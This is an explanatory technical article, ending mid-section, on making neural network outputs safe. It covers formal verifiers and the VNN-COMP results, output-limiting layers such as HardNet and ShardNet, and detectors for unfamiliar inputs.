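The variable t must be 0 or 1. Setting t = 1 forces h to equal z, and t = 0 forces h to be 0. The solver searches over the values of t and rules out large groups of combinations at once.

Dutta and colleagues combined such a solver with a faster search that follows the slope. To find the lowest output to within 0.1, their method works like this:

1. Pick an input and move downhill until the output stops falling.
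2. Ask the solver whether any input in the region gives an output at least 0.1 lower.
3. If one does, move there and go downhill again.
4. If none does, the current output minus 0.1 is a proved lower limit.

Suppose x in the three-unit network can be anything from −1,000 to 1,000 and the search starts at 700. The output there is 0 and the graph is flat, so the search has no downhill direction to follow. Nearly every random starting point has the same problem. But lower outputs exist inside the dip, so the solver must return an input there. Going downhill from that input lowers the output to −40, and the solver then finds no input with an output of −40.1 or below. Every restart lowers the output by at least 0.1, so the search always ends.

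Sherlock, a tool for computing a network's guaranteed output range, consistently handled random networks of up to 100 densely connected units or 250 sparsely connected ones. It was also applied to networks with as many as 1,500 units. One reason given for wanting a guaranteed range was that a network controlling a car might otherwise command the throttle beyond its rated limits.

### Straight-line limits and splitting

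Mixed-integer solvers become slow when many units are undecided. A linear relaxation avoids them by letting t take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For the undecided unit in the three-unit network, with x between 0 and 1, the conditions on h reduce to

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 1/2, h ≤ x/2

On a graph, these lines enclose a triangle that contains the true ReLU curve. Replacing h by x/2 gives an upper limit on the output of −80x + 160 × x/2 = 0, which is exact. Replacing h by 0 gives a lower limit of −80x, which is −80 at worst. But any line between the two lower edges is also a valid lower limit on h, and replacing h by one such line, (x − 1/2)/2, gives −80x + 80x − 40 = −40, which is exact too.

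Choosing the right line can therefore make the limit much tighter. α,β-CROWN, the competition's leading verifier, adjusts the slopes of these lines by gradient steps to get the tightest limit it can. Bounding with lines gives tighter limits than interval propagation because it keeps x in the formula, so the terms −80x and +80x can cancel. Boetius and colleagues point out that it also adds no error where the network is linear.

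With a single undecided unit the best line gives the exact range. With thousands, the gaps between the triangles and the true curves add up, and the limits may be too loose to prove anything. The tool then splits the problem, in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute limits for the whole region.
2. Stop if they prove the property, or if a trial input violates it.
3. Otherwise choose an undecided unit and make two smaller problems, one with the unit on and one with it off. Halving the range of an input is an alternative.
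4. Compute tighter limits for each part, discard the parts with a proof, and split the rest again.

Once a part has no undecided units, the network is linear there and its limits are exact, so the procedure always reaches an answer for a ReLU network if given enough time. The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately simple tool that computes straight-line limits without splitting. On a set of small aircraft networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139. The comparison is not entirely fair because the simple tool ran without a graphics processor.

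### The largest region with a proof

Engineers who know which outputs are acceptable can look for safe inputs by testing regions of different sizes, because a property that holds throughout a region also holds in every smaller region inside it. Suppose the output of Armstrong's network must stay within 0.002 of 0 and its inputs are usually near 2. Interval propagation proves the property for 1 to 3 in one pass. The property fails for 0 to 4, which contains the dip. The engineers next try a radius of 1.5, then 1.25, and keep halving the gap between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample. After ten halvings, they know the radius to within 0.001. The largest safe interval centred on 2 runs from about 0.998 to 3.002.

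The right-hand end could extend indefinitely, and it stops at 3.002 only because the interval was chosen to be symmetrical. The shape of the region matters more when there are several inputs. If two inputs, each between 0 and 1, are safe whenever their sum is at most 1, then letting one reach 0.8 restricts the other to 0.2. Many boxes then can't be widened for one input without being narrowed for another, so somebody has to decide which inputs need the widest ranges. For some networks, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property.

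### How hard the problem is in the worst case

On 19 August 1992, Armstrong guessed that finding the unwanted excursions was NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is among the hardest in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

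Armstrong used adaptive logic networks, which are trees of logic gates, as an example and treated them as a special case of neural networks. In the worst case, nobody knows a fast way to tell whether such a tree outputs 0 for every input or outputs 1 for some input. A single 1 would be an unwanted spike. Armstrong admitted that this was "not a great example", because someone who wants a constant 0 doesn't need a network to produce it, but hoped that somebody would build on it.

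Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues proved the result for ReLU networks in 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems by Edoardo Manino that borrows parts of the 2017 construction. In a simplified version, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. To keep fractions from counting as solutions, each variable x also contributes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of all these terms. Its lowest output when every variable can range from 0 to 1 is 0 if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and above 0 if none does.

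A tool that always found the exact output range quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. But the proof concerns the worst case, and many actual networks are far easier. Even on Manino's 100 problems, which have up to 100 variables each, three tools solved every problem in 2025, and four did in 2026.

Until recently, computer scientists could make a stronger claim based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above 0. Translating 3-SAT into a network adds only one unit per clause and two per variable, so the hypothesis implied that worst-case verification time must also grow exponentially with the number of units. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential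 Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). As n grows, the running time of such an algorithm eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c above 0.

The claim that verification needs exponential time no longer has that support. The 2017 proof didn't use the hypothesis, so verification is still NP-complete. Whether any NP-complete problem has a fast solution, the question known as P versus NP, remains open. The new algorithms don't necessarily make verification fast. A time such as 2^√n is less than exponential, but at n = 10,000 it is still 2^100 steps. Translating a network into 3-SAT also makes the problem much bigger. One of the aircraft networks has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. If each 32-bit multiplication takes about 1,000 logical variables, the translation has about 13 million variables. A 2^√n method could then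 take about 2^3,600 steps, which is longer than trying all 2^300 combinations of units being on or off.

### What the tools can prove

The aircraft networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs describing the flight and 300 units in six layers. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 questions. When Katz and colleagues first tried these properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed about two minutes per question, and three tools answered all 186. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found inputs that violate it in the other 47.

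The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, an input region, a required property and a time limit, and every team gets cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first in 2025 and 2026. In the main track, it answered 2,575 of 2,699 questions in 2025 (95%) and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026 (94%). The competing teams vote on which problem sets go into that track, which had 16 sets in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The 2026 figure falls to 91% without one set of small text classifiers, which supplies 1,080 of that year's questions.

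Counts for α,β-CROWN from Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues show what the networks and regions were like:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each question | Answered, 2025 | Answered, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Each input from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
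| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Box of flight conditions | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels of an image | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
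| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question about it and fewer than two-thirds of those about the transformers. A small region leaves most units firmly on or off, which can make even a huge network nearly linear there. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is, and the people who set those questions removed the ones that a simple method could prove. The limit for each transformer question was 100 seconds, but more time does not always help. In a separate run with 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six other image classifiers unanswered, even though their training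 was meant to make proofs easier. (Such training also costs accuracy.)

Armstrong wanted limits over the whole input region, and the control systems and lattice networks come closest to that. The tools can prove such limits when there are only a few inputs. For images, each proof covers a tiny neighbourhood of one picture, and nothing is proved about the inputs between these neighbourhoods. Even VGG16 is thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

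The results also compare proof and testing directly. SobolBox, a tool that spreads test points evenly and then searches near the highest and lowest outputs, reported in 2025 that 795 of the 1,080 text-classifier properties held. α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080, so at most 433 could hold, and SobolBox was wrong about at least 362 of its 795. In 2026, SobolBox found counterexamples to only 203 of the 662 false properties, so spreading out the tests was clearly not enough with 30 inputs.

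Kaulen's simple tool, which looks for bad inputs by following the slope, found all 662. An engineer who only wanted to find faults in these classifiers would not have needed proofs. But another benchmark, SoundnessBench, includes networks with hidden counterexamples, much like Armstrong's "neural net virus". The simple tool found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. DeMers's doubt that ordinary training would produce such a network still applies, since the designers planted these counterexamples.

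A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The competition accepts a tool's verdict of "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2025 all 50 SoundnessBench questions had a counterexample, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved, CORA reported 18, and both scored points for them. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody refuted any of them, but the people who set the questions had already removed those with counterexamples that they could find, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

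The best tools have a better record. The organisers judged only one of α,β-CROWN's answers in the 2026 main track to be wrong. They found no errors from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (Rounding errors are a separate problem.) Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that none exists can mean repeating the whole search. The organisers therefore want to eventually require tools to supply proofs with their verdicts.

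## The case for building the limit into the output

A verifier works on a finished network, so engineers must repeat the proof whenever the weights change, and the search for a proof can run out of time. They can avoid this search by choosing a design that cannot produce a forbidden output. The limit then holds for any weights and any training data, however unrepresentative. For example, sigmoid and ReLU output units cannot give a negative value.

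### Clipping

Clipping moves any output outside a pair of limits to the nearer limit:

clip(v) = max(lower, min(upper, v))

Fahlman recommended that Armstrong limit the network's output to the range between the lowest and highest training outputs, which here is −0.0018 to 0. With those limits, Armstrong's network gives −0.0018 for every x from 0 to 1, which is within the tolerance of 0.002. The weights are unchanged and the raw output at x = 1/2 is still −39.996, but that value never reaches whatever the network controls.

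Fahlman warned that a clipped function isn't smooth, because its graph has a corner wherever it meets a limit. The corner in this example is slight, since the slope at x = 0 jumps from about −0.07 to 0. Where corners matter, a sigmoid can replace the clip. The formula −0.002 + 0.004/(1 + e^(−f(x))) is smooth and stays between −0.002 and 0.002 whatever f(x) is.

Clipping can also stop training from correcting a mistake. If the raw output is −40 and the lower limit is −0.0018, a small change to the weights leaves the clipped output unchanged, so the training program has no direction in which to adjust them. Engineers can avoid this by clipping only after training, or by adding a penalty for raw outputs outside the limits.

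### Averaging stored values

Platt's proposal applies to radial basis networks. Each unit in such a network has a centre, and its response f_j(x) is strongest when the input x is at the centre and fades with distance. The usual network multiplies each response by a weight w_j and adds up the results. Platt recommended dividing by the total response as well, an idea he traced to work by John Moody and Christian Darken on neural networks and to older methods for interpolating scattered data:

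output = Σ w_j f_j(x) / Σ f_j(x)

To prove the limit, let a_j be the response of unit j divided by the total response. If no response is negative and at least one is positive, the a_j are all at least 0 and add up to 1. The output is Σ a_j w_j, a weighted average of the w_j, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them or higher than the largest. If the w_j are vectors, the output lies in their convex hull by the same argument.

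In the usual network the weights are small contributions that add up to an answer, but dividing also makes each weight a stored answer, and the units' responses determine how much it counts towards the output. If every unit's response falls to zero beyond a certain distance, only nearby stored answers count, which gives each part of the input space its own limit. Suppose Armstrong's whole-number outputs are the stored answers and each unit's response extends a distance of just under 1 in x. At x = 1/2 only the units at 0 and 1 respond, and both store −0.0018, so the output is −0.0018.

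The proof shows only that the output stays within the range of the stored values, which may be much wider than the range of the training outputs. For example, a network might have two very broad units, centred at 0 and 1, with responses e^(−(x − centre)²/100), and be trained on two examples, output 0 at x = 0 and output 1 at x = 1. If the stored values are 0 and 1, the network gives about 0.5 at both points and fits neither example. If training adjusts the stored values until the fit is exact, they become −99.5 and 100.5, and the output at x = 100 is about 76. Narrow units, with responses e^(−10(x − centre)²), avoid this problem because stored values of 0 and 1 then fit both examples to within 0.00005.

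Fahlman pointed out that narrow units never pick up long-range patterns in the data. For example, a network that stores the outputs of y = 2x + 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2 can never give more than 5, even at x = 10, where the correct output is 21.

### Models that only rise

When a monotone model's output never falls as any input rises, its lowest output over a box is at the corner where every input is at its lower limit, and its highest is at the opposite corner. To see why, start at the low corner and raise the inputs one at a time until they reach x. The output never falls on the way, so the value at x is at least the value at the corner. The same steps from x to the high corner give the upper limit. With ten inputs, two evaluations therefore replace Armstrong's grid of 10^30 tests. (If the output falls as some input rises, the two corners swap that input's limits.)

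Armstrong's proposal to make the output monotonic within each part of the input space would have ruled out the dip. If the interval from 0 to 1 were one of those parts, the function would have to be constant across it, because its outputs at 0 and 1 are equal.

In November 1992 Armstrong explained to a hobbyist who was building a flying robot how adaptive logic networks achieve this:

1. The designer converts each input into yes-or-no questions such as "is x at least 2.7?" Raising x can change an answer from no to yes, but never from yes to no.
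2. AND and OR gates preserve that direction, so raising x can't switch the tree's answer from yes to no either.
3. The tree answers the question "is the output at least y?", and a binary search over y finds the output. Ten evaluations are enough to pick out one of 1,024 levels.

An ordinary neural network is monotone if it has no negative weights and its units' response curves never fall. This condition excludes H1 in Armstrong's network, which has an input weight of −40. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) recalls a theorem that such networks can approximate any continuous function that never falls, on a bounded region, as closely as required. However, the theorem depends on the shape of the response curves. With ReLU units and no negative weights, the network's graph can only bend upwards, so it cannot closely match a function that climbs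 from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays at 1 until x = 2. The graph is never higher at x = 1 than the average of its values at 0 and 2, so the network is wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere.

Gauffriau and colleagues used monotone networks to get a stronger kind of guarantee, about how the output compares with the correct answer. One of their examples is a car's braking distance, where an underestimate could kill someone. Suppose braking distance rises with speed and is 20 metres at 60 km/h. The network must be trained to output at least 20 at 50 km/h. Between 50 and 60, its output is then at least 20, while the true distance is at most 20. If such intervals cover all speeds, the network never underestimates. A second network can be trained in the same way never to overestimate, so the truth must lie between the two outputs. The method works only if the true function is itself monotone,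 and with several inputs the intervals become boxes, whose number can grow as fast as a grid of tests.

Banning negative weights restricts what a network can learn. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) shows how to correct ordinary ReLU networks instead. For each training example, a solver looks for the worst counterexample, such as an otherwise identical house with fewer rooms but a higher predicted price. The program adds these counterexamples, with adjusted outputs, to the training data and retrains the network. Retraining removed 62% of counterexamples on average, so it does not guarantee monotonicity by itself.

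The guarantee comes from a second step at prediction time. The upper envelope replaces the output at x with the highest output at any input no greater than x. As x rises, this set of inputs only grows, so the highest output can't fall. For Armstrong's network with x from −5 to 5, the upper envelope is almost exactly 0 everywhere, so the dip disappears. The lower envelope, which takes the lowest output at any input no smaller than x, is also monotone, but it would give −39.996 for every x up to 1/2, spreading the dip across more than half the region. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better, which here would be the upper one.

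They found that the envelope caused little or no loss of accuracy. On Boston house prices, requiring the predicted price to fall as crime rises reduced the average squared error from 14.4 to 11.1 when they used both steps. That result comes from only three random splits of the data, and the error varied by 2 to 4 points between them. Each prediction can take a few seconds, which is acceptable for valuing a house but much too slow for flying an aircraft.

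### Projection onto linear limits

Several outputs often share a limit, and clipping each one separately won't enforce it. Suppose a network sets the power of two heaters that share a 6-kilowatt supply, and its raw output is 3 kilowatts for the first and 5 for the second. The total is 2 kilowatts too high, and taking 1 from each gives 2 and 4, the nearest allowed pair. A final step that moves a raw output into an allowed set is called a projection layer.

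Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, found a formula that enforces many such limits at once. It covers limits of the form

lower(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ upper(x)

where y is the list of raw outputs and each row of the matrix A(x) defines one combination of them, such as the total power. The matrix and the limits can depend on the input x, so the supply could be smaller at night. The corrected output is

P(y) = y + A⁺[ReLU(lower − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − upper)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

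The bracket lists how far each combination is below its lower limit or above its upper limit. Multiplying the formula by A shows why it works: AA⁺ is the identity matrix, so AP(y) equals Ay plus the bracket. This sum is Ay with every entry clipped to its limits. With a single output and A = 1, the formula is ordinary clipping.

Now suppose the first heater also has its own limit of 4 kilowatts. The rows of A are (1, 0) for the first heater and (1, 1) for the total, so the raw output (3, 5) gives Ay = (3, 8). The limits are 4 and 6, and the bracket is (0, −2). The rows of A⁺ are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the correction is (0, −2) and the result is (3, 3). The first heater was within its limit and stays at 3 kilowatts, while the second drops from 5 to 3. The nearest allowed point is still (2, 4), but HardNet doesn't return it because it never changes a combination already within its limits.

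The formula has two conditions. For every input, some output must satisfy all the limits, and no row of A can be a combination of the others, so A can't have more rows than there are outputs. Adding a third limit, of 4 kilowatts on the second heater, breaks the second condition, and AAᵀ then has no inverse. Replacing A⁺ with the standard substitute, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, turns (3, 5) into about (2.67, 3.67), whose total of 6.33 is still too high.

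Min and Azizan tested HardNet by training networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then testing them from −2 to 2. The limits on the output were known across the whole range. An ordinary network had an average squared error of 1.85 and broke a limit by as much as 3.2. Adding a penalty for broken limits during training raised these figures to 2.36 and 3.7. The network with HardNet had an error of 0.16 and broke no limits, so building in the known limits partly made up for the missing data.

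In a second test, networks had to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 limits, half of them equations. HardNet's solutions met every limit and came within about 1.3% of the conventional solver's value, at nearly 180 times the speed. An ordinary network broke all 50 equations. A third test involved steering a simulated vehicle around obstacles. HardNet's average cost was 519, compared with 948 for a standard safe controller and 422 for an ordinary network that ignored the limits. (Whether obeying a limit at each moment keeps a vehicle safe over many steps is a separate question.)

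### What a projected network can still represent

Enforcing a limit might make a network useless. For example, a network that always outputs 0 never exceeds 1, but it can't represent any other function. A family of networks has the universal approximation property if, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some network in the family stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. Ordinary neural networks have this property if they are large enough. Min and Azizan proved that adding their layer preserves it for every function that obeys the limits, provided the two conditions on the formula hold and A(x) changes continuously with x.

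The proof compares errors before and after the projection. Let g be a target function that obeys the limits, and let e be the distance between the raw output and g. Because Ag is within the limits, Ay can't be further outside them than it is from Ag, a distance of at most ‖A‖e. Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The correction is therefore no longer than ‖A⁺‖‖A‖e, which gives

error after projection ≤ (1 + ‖A⁺‖‖A‖) × e

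Over a closed, bounded region the factor in brackets has a largest value, so making the raw error small enough makes the final error as small as required. For the heaters with two limits, the factor is about 3.6, and a raw error of 0.01 kilowatts can grow to at most 0.036. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set is better still, because it never increases the distance to any allowed target. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.)

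The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and it doesn't specify how much data that would take. A projected network that can represent every function within the limits can also represent bad ones, including any with excursions small enough to stay within those limits.

### Limits that the formula does not cover

Four newer layers deal with other kinds of limit. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex sets in general, including curved ones such as balls. It describes the allowed set as the overlap of two simpler sets, usually a flat surface and a box, each easy to project onto. The layer alternates between the two projections and gets closer to the nearest allowed point with every round. Its final answer lies exactly on the flat surface, which encodes the equations, but may still be slightly outside the box, which encodes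 the inequalities, because the layer stops after a finite number of rounds. In their tests, Grontas and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the answer broke no limit by more than 0.001 and was within 5% of the best one. Πnet solved the vast majority, including problems with 1,000 variables.

*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) allows limits that are not convex or linear. In each round, the layer approximates the curved limits with straight ones near the current output, then takes a shortened HardNet step. Suppose the limit is y² ≤ 1 and the raw output is 3. Without the shortening, successive rounds give 1.667, 1.133, 1.008 and 1.00003. These values approach 1, but all of them are still over the limit. The designer can allow for this by setting a slightly stricter limit than the real one.

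The proof for HardNet++ assumes that the limits are smooth enough and that the layer never gets stuck while a limit is still broken. In a vehicle-steering test with 100 starting positions, its results were on average 1.4% worse than a conventional solver's. DC3, an earlier method that also corrects its outputs in repeated steps, was 13.6% worse. After 500 rounds, HardNet++ still broke one equation of motion by 0.058, whereas DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly.

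*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes HardNet's restriction on the number of linear limits. Its layer takes the limits singly and in combination, finds a point where each case holds exactly, discards any point that breaks another limit, and picks the remaining point nearest to the raw output. The heaters with all three limits give six cases. For a raw output of (3, 5), the remaining points are (2, 4) and (4, 2), and the layer picks (2, 4). A second network can learn to move these points along the edge of the allowed set when that improves the result. Zhao and colleagues also proved universal approximation.

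The number of combinations can nearly double with each new limit. One test of CAffNet had only five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. Each equation counts as two inequalities, and that already makes 1,023 combinations. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds to solve 1,000 such problems, while a conventional solver took 26 seconds. HardNet took 0.002 seconds but slightly broke nearly every equation. In a robot test, CAffNet broke no limits, but its cost was nearly twice that of HardNet, which hit obstacles. The layer's output can also jump from one surviving point to another as the input changes.

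*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) deals with allowed sets made of separate pieces. If a vehicle must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its sideways position y might have to be at most −1 or at least 1. Platt's averaging fails here because the average of −1 and 1 is 0, where the vehicle would hit the obstacle. In ShardNet, a second network predicts which piece is nearest, and the layer projects the output onto that piece. A wrong prediction may send the vehicle the long way round, but the output is still allowed. The layer works only if at least one piece isn't empty.

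Chung and Kousik compared ShardNet with a method that repairs a trained controller until it is safe. Both had to imitate a given controller as closely as the limits allowed, and ShardNet's error was 0.3, against 0.8 for the repaired network. In another test, the limits came from a second learned model. When that model had passed verification, all the simulated runs stayed within the limits. With an unverified model, about 20 of 3,000 runs broke a safety limit, and in about 5 ShardNet found no allowed output.

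| Layer | Limits | Guarantee | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet (Min and Azizan) | Linear, no more than the number of outputs | Exact | 100 outputs, 100 limits |
| Πnet (Grontas and colleagues) | Convex | Exact for equations, to a tolerance for inequalities | 1,000 outputs, 1,000 limits |
| HardNet++ (Goertzen and colleagues) | Nonlinear | To a tolerance, under assumptions | 50 outputs, 80 limits |
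| CAffNet (Zhao and colleagues) | Linear, any number | Exact | 5 outputs, 8 limits |
| ShardNet (Chung and Kousik) | Separate pieces with flat sides | Exact if an allowed output exists | 1 output, more than 5,000 pieces |

The exact guarantees for complicated sets come from small problems, and the layer with the largest test meets its limits only to within a tolerance. All of these tests are far smaller than a modern image or language model. However, the difficulty of the projection depends on the number of outputs and limits, not on the size of the network, so two outputs from a huge network would be no harder to project than two from a small one.

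Training a network with the layer in place lets it learn how the layer will change its raw outputs. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer to a robot controller only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

### Who supplies the limit

DeMers argued that nobody can guarantee a safe result without some knowledge of the true function, and that Armstrong had assumed such knowledge by taking "safe" to mean bounded in a particular way. If the designer knows the bound, DeMers asked, "why not build it in?" This is good advice for many machines. The equipment determines a heater's maximum power or a throttle's range, so the designer can look up the limit without any training data.

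Building the limit into the output helps much less when the designer doesn't know which output is correct. A program that reads handwriting must be free to output any letter, because every letter is right for some picture. The allowed set is then the whole alphabet, so a guarantee that the output is a letter is almost useless. A limit can also be wrong or incomplete, and may even exclude the right action. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers only the limits that someone has specified, and they recommend independent checks and monitoring for dangerous uses.

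Some limits depend on a model of the world that may be wrong. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) uses HardNet's formula in a program that estimates a machine's hidden state from its sensors. The formula forces the estimates to settle down instead of drifting apart, but only for a learned model of the machine. Extending the guarantee to the real machine requires assuming that the learned model is accurate enough.

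Even a correct limit allows large errors. If a furnace can safely run at 600 to 1,000 degrees and a batch of metal needs 700, an output of 1,000 is within the limit but ruins the batch.

The best reply is to make the limit depend on the input. If a simple, trusted formula gives the right temperature to within 20 degrees, a projection layer can keep the network's output within 20 degrees of the formula's. The largest possible error for that batch then falls from 300 degrees to 40, because the output and the true temperature could each be 20 degrees from the formula's value, in opposite directions. Within that range, the network can still improve on the formula. Without a trusted formula, the designer can use Platt's local averages, which keep the output close to nearby stored answers, or the paired over- and underestimates of Gauffriau and colleagues. Local averages are reliable only if the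 true function has no peak between the stored points, and the paired estimates only if it is monotone.

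## The case for recognising unfamiliar inputs and falling back

A proof and a built-in limit both require someone to specify a region or a limit in advance. Lambert doubted that anyone could do this fully for a real system, because nobody can foresee every input. Lambert's example was a network that reads handwritten characters. It may do well on new characters, but an ordinary classifier must give every input one of its known labels, so it will also label a random pattern of dots as a character. Lambert predicted that such networks would "dramatically fail in the real world" and proposed leaving unfamiliar inputs unclassified, which researchers now call abstention.

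Something else must then decide what to do. In the post that opened the thread, Lambert preferred a human pilot to a computer for unforeseen events, because a pilot can draw on experience. Lambert also described the usual engineering precaution of running several systems with different parts and software and checking that they agree. Neural networks seemed to Lambert to have some of this redundancy already, since one broken connection should change the output only slightly. Armstrong replied that a single wrong weight could throw off a whole network. In Armstrong's small network, for example, doubling the output weight on H1 changes f(0) from −0.002 to 39.996.

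### Enforcing the region that a proof assumes

A proof over an input region guarantees a safe output only for inputs in that region. A check in front of the network can keep other inputs from reaching it. Interval propagation proved that the output of Armstrong's network stays within 0.002 of 0 for x from 1 to 3. If the engineers run the network only when x is in that interval and output 0 otherwise, the combined system stays within 0.002 of 0 for every x, including 1/2. The check takes two comparisons and is always right if the sensor reports x correctly.

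Checking whether an input lies inside a box of allowed values is much less useful for images. If every pixel can take any value from black to white, the box contains all possible pictures, so the check excludes none. Engineers then have to estimate which inputs are familiar, and a detector built on such an estimate can reject a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one. Any guarantee that relies on the detector has to allow for the misses.

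### Estimating the density of the training data

One kind of detector measures how crowded the training data are around a new input:

1. Put a bell-shaped bump on each training input and average the bumps. The height of the resulting curve is the estimated density.
2. Calculate the density at some held-out familiar inputs, and set a threshold that only a few of them, say 1%, fall below.
3. In use, reject any input whose density is below the threshold.

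Suppose the training inputs for Armstrong's network are the whole numbers from −5 to 5, and each bump has a standard deviation of 0.1. The density is 0.36 at x = 0 and 0.000003 at x = 1/2, so the detector easily catches the input that causes the excursion. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the densities are 0.092 and 0.090, so the detector treats 1/2 as about as familiar as a whole number. The width of the bumps is an assumption about how far from each example the model can be trusted, much like the smoothness assumption behind the model.

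Density can also be misleading when each input contains many numbers. Suppose an input has 1,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all the numbers are 0, about 10^217 times higher than at a typical sample, but samples nearly always lie at a distance of between 29 and 34 from that point. A detector that rejects only low densities would accept an input of all zeros, although it looks nothing like the data.

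In the 1990s, researchers at Aston University and Lloyd's Register, which assesses the safety of industrial equipment and software, worked on a way to assess neural networks. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues defined extrapolation as prediction where the training data are sparse. By that definition, predicting inside the hole in Armstrong's data would count as extrapolation. They recommended that safety-critical systems monitor the novelty of their inputs, which also tests the assumption that the data source has not changed since training.

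One of their two case studies was Questar, a medical product that uses electrical recordings of the brain to score how awake a patient is each second. It analysed a night's sleep in 10 seconds, compared with about an hour by hand. The developers had tested it thoroughly, but it tended to label novel data as "wakefulness" and had no monitor to detect such data. They had also built error bars, which give a range of likely values around each output, but these did not generalise well to new data either. Nobody knew how a different type of recorder would affect the results.

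### Boxes around the hidden units

A second kind of detector examines the network's internal values instead of its inputs. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built one as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its training examples and record the outputs of the units in a late layer. Keep only the examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each class, group similar records into clusters.
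3. Draw the smallest box around each cluster, using the lowest and highest value of each unit.
4. In use, accept the network's answer only if the new record falls inside a box for the class that the network chose.

In their small example, the first unit takes values from 0.30 to 0.52 on one class, and the second takes values from 0.45 to 0.51. On the other class, the ranges are 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39. The monitor rejects a new input that produces (0.2, 0.4) because it is outside both classes' boxes. It also rejects a familiar input that produces (0.53, 0.48), a false alarm, because that is just outside the first box. Enlarging that box by 10% would make the monitor accept the familiar input, but also more unfamiliar ones.

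Armstrong's network shows why the clusters matter. For whole-number inputs from −5 to 5, the pair (H1, H2) is always close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). A single box around all these pairs covers almost the whole square from 0 to 1 in both coordinates. At x = 1/2 the pair is (0.00005, 0.00005), which is inside that box, so the monitor accepts the input. With two clusters, the monitor uses a tiny box near (1, 0) and another near (0, 1), and it rejects 1/2.

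Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and used the others as unfamiliar inputs. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image. When they also used the familiar test images to build the boxes, the false alarms disappeared, often with little loss of detection, indicating that the boxes had been built from too few examples. The traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, needed looser boxes from the start. Adding examples can only enlarge a box, so it can't help the monitor catch the unfamiliar images it misses. No monitor on a given layer can distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if both produce the same values there.

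### The model's own confidence

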